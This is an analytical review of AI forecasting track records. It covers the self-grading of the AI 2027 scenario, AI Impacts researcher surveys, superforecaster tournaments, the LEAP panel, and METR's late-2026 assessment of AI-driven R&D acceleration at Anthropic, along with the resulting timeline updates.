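By August the authors put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Kokotajlo used 75, which implies an automated coder in mid-2027, and moved his forecast one month earlier in response. But the August figure covers a different list of predictions. The authors had removed old ones, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and the coding test in the table had been among the slowest results. They had also removed some predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace. The rise from 65 per cent therefore doesn't by itself show that AI had sped up.

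In August the authors acknowledged that the merger of China's AI projects, which the scenario described for mid-2026, had not happened, and that a survey measuring how much the public cared about AI showed no rise. They called the survey result their biggest predictive error. In February they had noted that one passage they marked as correct was already true when they wrote it.

Their grade was stricter than some outsiders'. In autumn 2025, about six months after the scenario was published, *Checking in on AI-2027* had put progress roughly one month behind it, which is around 83 per cent of the predicted pace. A reader of the February grading would have guessed 75 to 80 per cent. There is therefore little sign that the authors graded themselves generously, but grading one's own work has other problems. For example, the scenario had described companies as "frequently" updating their models,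 and the authors counted this as right. One reader had taken it to mean daily or weekly retraining, and gave it a B or B minus.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a joint analysis with the AI Futures Project, examines a survey of forecasts for 2025 run by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. The respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on the same coding test by the end of the year, but the best result was 81 per cent. They also predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. The AI 2027 scenario overestimated the test score too, but its revenue forecast was much closer.

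### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to superintelligence

Kokotajlo had published a similar scenario in August 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like", which tells a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but, by his own account, "chickened out". The AI Futures Project says on its website that the post "held up well", and Kokotajlo cites the post as a reason to trust his intuition, since he used almost nothing else to write it.

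The reputation of Kokotajlo's 2021 post rests on a general impression that it "held up well", which is less exact than the later grading. One LessWrong user asked how surprising the post had been. The user argued that *AI 2027* reads like the default expectation of well-informed people in 2025, so the few people who followed deep learning closely in 2021 might have found the earlier post just as ordinary. If so, its accuracy shows that Kokotajlo belonged to a well-informed group, but not that he foresaw more than others in it. Even that had some value in 2021, when many forecasters expected much slower progress and Lifland's median for AGI was 2060.

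Accurate predictions about 2026 support a forecast of superintelligence only to the extent that people who doubt the forecast would have predicted something else for 2026. Suppose a reader gives a 30 per cent chance to the view that AI will soon automate its own research and advance rapidly, and 70 per cent to the view that its progress will level off and it will remain a useful tool. If the events of 2022 to 2026 were 80 per cent likely under the first view and 60 per cent likely under the second, seeing them happen raises the probability of the first view from 30 per cent to only 36. If they were 20 per cent likely under the second view, that probability would rise to 63 per cent.

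An early LessWrong reader of *AI 2027* found most of it plausible up to the end of 2026, but disagreed from the point in early 2027 where an AI called Agent-2 triples the speed of its company's algorithmic progress. Correct predictions for all of 2025 and 2026 would hardly have affected that disagreement. Stretching the rest of the timeline by the same factor would also be risky, because the early part mostly continues existing trends, while the later part needs AI to start speeding up its own development.

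The most directly relevant figure, how much AI speeds up AI research, was one of the weakest in the grading. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February, the authors estimated that the speedup in late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of that year. One of them explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the very low score for the speedup mostly reflected this revised baseline, not slow growth since. The AI Futures Project also admitted that it had only a rough idea of the true speedup.

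## Forecasting panels and researcher surveys against forum forecasters

The AI Futures Project chose what to predict and then graded its own predictions. Survey teams and forecasting panels put fixed questions to many people and publish the combined answers, whatever the results. These combined forecasts mostly put AGI much later than the best-known forum forecasters do, and many recent ones have been too low on AI benchmark scores. Three projects show how much the methods vary.

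| | AI Impacts' surveys | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | June to October 2022 | Since summer 2025 |
| Who takes part | Researchers who recently published at leading AI venues | 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks | AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public |
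| What they do | Answer one questionnaire | Forecast, argue in teams and revise, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning | Answer new questions every month, and some old ones again |
| How answers are combined | Average of individual probability curves | Median | Mostly the median of each group |

### A survey of people who publish on AI

Katja Grace, who found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet, has led all four of AI Impacts' surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Each respondent who is asked about timing gives three estimates. Half give the years by which a milestone has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible, and the other half usually give the probability that it will be feasible in 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution,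 a lopsided curve that starts at zero, to each person's three estimates and then averages the curves.

The two versions give very different results. For machines that can do every task, the average curve reached 50 per cent after 17 years when researchers supplied the dates, and after 34 years when they supplied the probabilities. AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it weights them equally, which gives 24 years, or 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and averaging the curves also require several judgement calls.

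An average can hide very different sets of opinions. The 2023 curve put the chance that machines could do every task by 2027 at 10 per cent. That average would result if every researcher thought the chance was one in ten, or if a tenth of them were certain and the rest ruled it out.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues say the second also requires economic deployment, but AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases.

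| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is hard to defend, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers expected AI to do everything better than people and then go unused for generations. But few researchers answered both questions, because AI Impacts randomly assigned them to different people. The gap therefore probably comes from the wording or context of the questions.

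Grace and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference between the answers about tasks and occupations, without choosing one. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives a simpler explanation, that somebody who builds vision software may never have considered the question and makes up an answer on the spot.

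The latest survey contains a similar oddity. The researchers surveyed expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, which is 12 years after they expected machines to do every task better than people. The dates themselves are therefore not very informative. The changes between surveys are more informative because the questions stayed nearly the same, and on both questions the date has moved earlier twice in a row.

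AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the team invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses and removed those from people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and respondents gave them before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was the starting point for the AI 2027 model.

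The surveys' record on nearer milestones is uneven. A few months after ChatGPT came out, Alexander graded the forecasts for 32 of them, from folding laundry to writing a school history essay. By his count, the 2016 respondents had been too early on six and too late on six, which is about what good median forecasts should produce. The 2022 respondents did much worse, with nine milestones arriving earlier than they expected and none later. Some had already been reached when they answered. A program beat professional poker players in 2019, for example, but the typical respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more within about three months of the survey, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

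Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a problem of that difficulty. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half the shift expected under Platt's law, in which the predicted wait stays constant. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because "about six years" happened to be a good answer to many questions that year.

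### Superforecasters and the Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament to get more considered answers. Participants went through four stages over four months and had an incentive to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would lead to agreement, but in most categories of risk they did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

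By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
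| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad figure has become the standard example of superforecasters failing on AI. Events with a 2.3 per cent probability should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such miss would prove little. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, though they are not fully independent because all of them depended on how fast language models improved. The experts' 8.6 per cent was about what Christiano had given in his bet with Yudkowsky, so forum users did not clearly outperform the panels.

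The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, perhaps because experts generally expect rapid progress in their own field rather than because they had more insight. That tendency would also explain why they did worse on climate technology. The median expert forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the median superforecast was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected almost twice as much carbon capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. Across all the questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate.

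Neither group's typical member beat either of two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It seemed slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat the trend rule. Forum forecasters who extend METR's chart are using a version of that trend rule.

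The Institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to learn whose views on long-run risk to trust. But the correlations between people's accuracy and the risk they assigned to various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A weak link could exist, because a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to tell from chance with 169 people, and 38 questions on several subjects measure individual skill only roughly. However, the tournament gives no evidence that good short-range forecasters support either the alarmed or the relaxed view of AI.

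### What LEAP means by AGI in 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute uses LEAP to track changes in opinion. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May, gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard is demanding but falls short of superintelligence.

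These dates are conditional. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the median was 80 per cent. They then gave dates assuming that this happens. Experts put the 50 per cent point at 2050, so the overall chance by then is roughly 0.8 × 50 per cent, or 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, which falls somewhere in the late 2050s, since experts put the 75 per cent point at 2065. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of two questions. Comparing 2050 with Kokotajlo's median mixes different milestones and leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel does not agree this century.

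Asking what panelists will say avoids having to settle now what counts as AGI, but the answers can be mistaken for probabilities of the outcome itself. An earlier LEAP report presented 23 per cent as the probability of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030, when experts had estimated the share of panelists who would choose that scenario as the closest match. An expected share of 23 per cent could mean that everyone is sure 23 per cent of the panel will choose the scenario, in which case there is no chance that most will, or that everyone sees a 23 per cent chance that the whole panel will choose it. After criticism in which titotal seems to have played an important part, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its EA Forum post, *Introducing LEAP*.

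Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the Institute's blog post about another LEAP survey lost the nuance of the full report. The company has an interest in how people judge superforecasters, but the correction over the 23 per cent shows that summaries of formal forecasts do cause problems.

METR's longest time horizon nearly reached the LEAP panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey had even closed. At 80 per cent success, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Naam gives 4 hours for the same model.

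The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would keep doubling about every seven months, METR's average since 2019. Under the faster, more recent trend that Kokotajlo adopted that spring, with a doubling every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

The panel's median expert forecast of an 8-hour horizon in 2030 is harder to explain. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would have to take well over two years. Nothing in METR's record suggests such a sudden slowdown, and superforecasters expected an 8-hour horizon in 2028. Panelists may have answered the two questions without checking their answers against each other, as respondents to AI Impacts' surveys seem to do.

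### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares how well different groups forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, and only company leaders were too optimistic, though only slightly.

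He compares different kinds of forecasts. In March 2025 he published an article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030, with figures for where current trends would lead by the end of 2026. He says these were not formal forecasts, and judges about three to be on track and three or four too slow. He joined LEAP that August and made forecasts there that he calls formal but rushed. These can be compared with the other panelists' forecasts.

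| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Averages well below Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 to 3.5 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours in May |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
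| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier AI | OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July |

The panel's forecasts for the two benchmarks were far off. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97 per cent until 2030. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He had also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. He had corrected for both by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts improved.

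His claim about "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey shows a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the best result was 40.7. The same respondents expected 60 per cent on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where the result was 72.6, and their forecast for the cybersecurity test Cybench was 20 points too low. But they were volunteers answering fixed questions, and they were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, so the failure of particular forecasters on that benchmark is weak evidence against structured forecasting.

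Todd's score for himself is also provisional. He counts three of his five LEAP forecasts as within his stated ranges, but those on METR's horizon and revenue have deadlines at the end of 2026, and the revenue forecast may prove too high. The two clear misses were both about benchmarks, and he missed both because he underestimated how fast models would improve.

He is generous to company leaders. His rule is that whatever they expected in six months would actually take six to 18 months, which at the upper end is a considerable error. It also matters how the rule extends to longer forecasts. In March 2025, Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, about 22 months later. Adding up to a year would put the latest date in early 2028, while tripling the wait would put it in the autumn of 2030. We can't tell which method to use from a benchmark record that spans only 18 months.

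### From benchmarks to superintelligence

Mathematics gives the best evidence that success on benchmarks can carry over to harder problems. Todd had expected a large gap between exam-like problems with known answers and new discoveries, and had put the chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027 at 7 per cent. In September 2026 AI seemed to have solved one, 28 years before the date in AI Impacts' latest survey, although mathematicians may take years to validate the result formally. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that others have since verified it.

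However, computers can't check most work the way they can check a proof. Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the tasks it can handle there are far shorter than benchmark trends suggest. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. Naam's analysis contains little data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail. If he is right about the other two companies, a forecaster could predict every benchmark perfectly and still expect automated research years too early.

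Williams accepts the forum forecasters' record on capabilities but doubts their claims about speed and scale. He contrasts the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent with the success of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. That comparison favours the forums because it sets one forecaster, who became famous partly for being right, against the combined answer of a group. Todd cites Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, as someone who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and this example has the same weakness. A panel's failures stay on record alongside its successes, but hardly anybody remembers the 2021 forum posts that turned out wrong.

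### Where little changed

Panels have done better on the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, confirms that there have been none. Their forecasts were a useful correction for anyone who assumed that rising AI test scores would quickly transform the economy. But they are weak evidence of special skill, because assuming that nothing would change leads to the same forecast, and a forecaster who expected AGI early could have made it too. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

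LEAP's members have also revised their views in line with events. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Experts now give level 10 an 11 per cent chance, so they are far from dismissing superintelligence, even though their median date for AGI is 2050.

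Grace defends the surveys on more modest grounds in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation is vague about the subject, the team pays respondents, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. She thinks the 15 per cent response rate was normal or high for so large a mailing, though it fell to 10 per cent in the next round. She calls the answers "rough estimates" and does not claim that they are reliable forecasts. She argues that governments have to act on some guess about AI, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding.

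The tournament's next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. Under the scoring Christiano and Yudkowsky used for their bet, the experts would come out ahead by more than 3 bits if he has, and the superforecasters by only about an eighth of a bit if he has not.

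## The November 2026 shift after METR's report on Anthropic

Naam's doubts about fast automation rested on data from OpenAI and Google, with little from Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR filled part of that gap with a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. After eleven weeks of study, its staff concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) into 2027. By the end of the month, a blogger who had at first endorsed METR's findings argued that people had updated too quickly.

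### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work done between 12 August and 29 October. METR's team did the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw staff surveys, figures on computing power and headcount, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got the chance to.

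The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. METR judged overall that progress was "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, but only for well-specified tasks. It added that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

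According to Brinsa, the confidence interval reflects only the error in each model's score, so it leaves out the uncertainty in METR's assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about as well, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

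Unusually low growth between 2023 and 2025 would also inflate the ratio, and METR warned that this may have happened, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's old rate was 20 per cent below its normal rate, 1.9 times the old rate is only about 1.5 times the normal one.

Outsiders could not have made this measurement, because it depends on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical document for a smaller public model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and the newer models raised it to 1.9. Zvi thinks someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no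 lasting change in the trend, but the unreleased models make that harder to argue.

### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute (the computation it uses to train models) had not caused the company's acceleration. Its subjective guess was that AI assistance accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but it thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

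Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Both explanations fit the benchmark trend, so METR had to weigh them using interviews and internal records.

METR's report includes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Someone who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result, and the experiment may be useless.

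METR had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May, when it reviewed a risk report that used the survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research (METR, 2026). METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic used that survey to show that AI helped less than some feared, whereas the Slack polls suggest that it helps enormously, but METR gave little weight to either.

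### What the public could not check

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on the removed material. Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

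Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

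The redactions matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because new information had changed its understanding of the possible bottlenecks several times. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge whether METR's latest view is better than its earlier ones.

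In an earlier case, a public summary left out relevant detail. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that the speed-up from AI was substantial but had not reached a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

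### From 1.9 to 1.7

The AI Futures Project needed a slightly different number for its model, namely how much faster progress was because of AI. Under the simplest reading of METR's estimates, this is

1 + (AI's share of the acceleration) × (growth ratio − 1)

A share of 0.8 and a ratio of 1.9 give a result of 1.72. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7. Other figures from METR's report give very different results. The table includes a share of 50 per cent because it is the lowest that could still be called a majority.

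| Growth ratio | Where it comes from | AI's share 80% | AI's share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest result under other assumptions | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.8 | Top of the confidence interval | 2.44 | 1.90 |

Lifland and colleagues put a 1.7-fold speedup in overall AI progress about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 is higher, at 1.9, but it covers only algorithmic progress. The 1.7 figure also includes progress from more computing power, which AI assistance hardly affects. If half of all progress comes from algorithms, AI has to make algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. For the same reason, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

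The group's own model had given this a low probability. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

When a result is this unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80 per cent of the time if it were true, and 10 per cent of the time if the real speed-up were lower. Someone who fully trusted the August model would move from 4 per cent to 25 per cent, and would still think the measurement was probably too high. Someone who gave equal weight to the model and to a separate estimate of 25 per cent would move from 14.5 per cent to 58 per cent. The forecasters reacted more like the second person. They had some reason to, since Halstead had already called the model too confident in August. They also spent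 part of the November post looking for the model's flaws, without reaching a firm conclusion.

### The routes to 2027

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research done at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
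| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The straight-line method assumes that AI keeps improving at the recent rate and that automation does not speed it up. It still gives 2027, which suggests that the result does not require an explosive feedback loop, though it relies on the recent rate being real and on the group's estimate of how much taste a superhuman researcher needs.

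In Davidson's model, superintelligence is about a year away, but only if there is a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software fast enough to keep accelerating without extra hardware. The date in the table therefore depends on an assumption that many sceptics dispute.

The method based on automation levels uses a scale that Anthropic published in September, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction with human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of this work led by Claude rose from below 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A straight line through 1 and 26 per cent reaches 90 per cent in about November 2027, and an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it in early 2027.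 SAR would not necessarily arrive on either date, because a company that relied on automated researchers alone would have nobody to oversee them. By August, Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

Self-reported uplift gives the latest date in the table, although it is the evidence most likely to be exaggerated. If staff have always overstated their uplift by the same factor, their reports still show the right growth rate, and only the starting level is wrong. Halving every report would delay the date by one doubling time. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reports may be too optimistic, but they also think steady exponential growth may be too cautious an assumption.

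The February 2027 median came from running the group's existing model many times and discarding every run that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining runs, AI usually had better research taste already, about that of a median human researcher in September 2026. The dates became later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The part of the speed-up above 1 would then have grown from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, doubling about every three and a third months. That is very fast, but slower than in most runs that matched only the November figure.

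The agreement among these methods is less impressive than it looks in the table, because each uses METR's estimate, Anthropic's accounts of its own work or assumptions from the group's earlier model. If October's acceleration was partly a temporary effect at one company, most of the dates are too early for the same reason.

All the forecasters now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50 per cent. The group named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change and called for the industry to pause or slow development. They said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent. They thought the modelling might contain errors, but that these were very unlikely to undermine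 the main conclusions.

### Whether automated research leads to superintelligence

Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer of METR's report that largely confirmed its findings. On 22 November, he explained in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* why he had become uncomfortable with that position (Tadepalli, 2026).

He began with the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up AI research, which is evidence about SAR. People with long timelines often accept that AI research could soon be automated, but expect a different bottleneck, such as the time it takes to collect data, to hold AI back in other fields. METR's report contains no evidence on whether they are right. Tadepalli found such a bottleneck plausible for tasks whose results are hard to judge, but said he had not thought about it enough to argue for it.

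This disagreement can produce very different forecasts for TED-AI. One forecaster might give SAR a 75 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50 per cent chance, which implies that if SAR arrives by then, there is a two-in-three chance that TED-AI does too. Someone who accepts the 75 per cent but puts that second chance at one in five gets 15 per cent for TED-AI. METR's report could persuade both people to raise the 75 per cent without bringing them any closer on how likely TED-AI is to follow in time.

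Tadepalli overstated the group's forecast by summarising it as "superintelligence in 2027". TED-AI is a lower bar than superintelligence, and the forecasters' probabilities ranged from 35 to 65 per cent, so some of them thought even TED-AI would probably not arrive in time. His point about the missing link applies to the forecast as they stated it, but does not affect their dates for SAR.

### Computing power for experiments

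Tadepalli proposed another cause for the acceleration, faster growth in experimental compute, which is the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. Tadepalli and Cotra, who had written her own explainer, had both assumed that experimental compute stayed on trend.

He thought this very unlikely. When AI makes researchers more productive, each of them can make good use of more compute, so a sensible company gives them more. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, he calculated that if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate and AI uplift stayed the same, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast. He therefore expected experimental compute to be about as important as AI uplift.

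His figure does not quite support that. An extra 0.24 is a little over a quarter of the 0.9 to be explained in METR's estimate, or about a third if the causes multiply rather than add. Either share is more than the 20 per cent that METR left for all causes other than AI, so AI's share would have to be lower than 80 per cent, but it could still be more than half. For the two causes to be equally important, experimental compute would have had to grow even faster than he supposed.

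Part of that growth would be due to AI if the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive. The difference between AI's help and extra computing power still matters for a forecast. AI's help can improve with every new model, but a company that shifts computing power from other uses to experiments will eventually have little left to shift, and must then wait for new chips and data centres.

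### What researchers would give up

Tadepalli's most detailed argument was about the self-reported uplift. In his explainer, he had put a 7-fold "serial labor acceleration" into Greenblatt's model and found that it could make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that with a 4-fold acceleration, a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have every technical employee work four times as fast without it, in meetings, writing and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt had thought even a 4-fold acceleration very unlikely at Anthropic.

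Tadepalli then calculated that, with a 7-fold acceleration, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its frontier AI. The share is so high because faster people are worth more than extra people, who have to coordinate and get in each other's way. His figures fit a rule under which doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as quadrupling the staff. Making everyone 7 times as fast is then worth as much as having 49 times the staff, so a company with the AI could keep one researcher in 49 and still do as much as its full staff would without it. By the same rule, the 12-fold uplift in the Slack polls would let Anthropic lose more than 99 per cent of its researchers.

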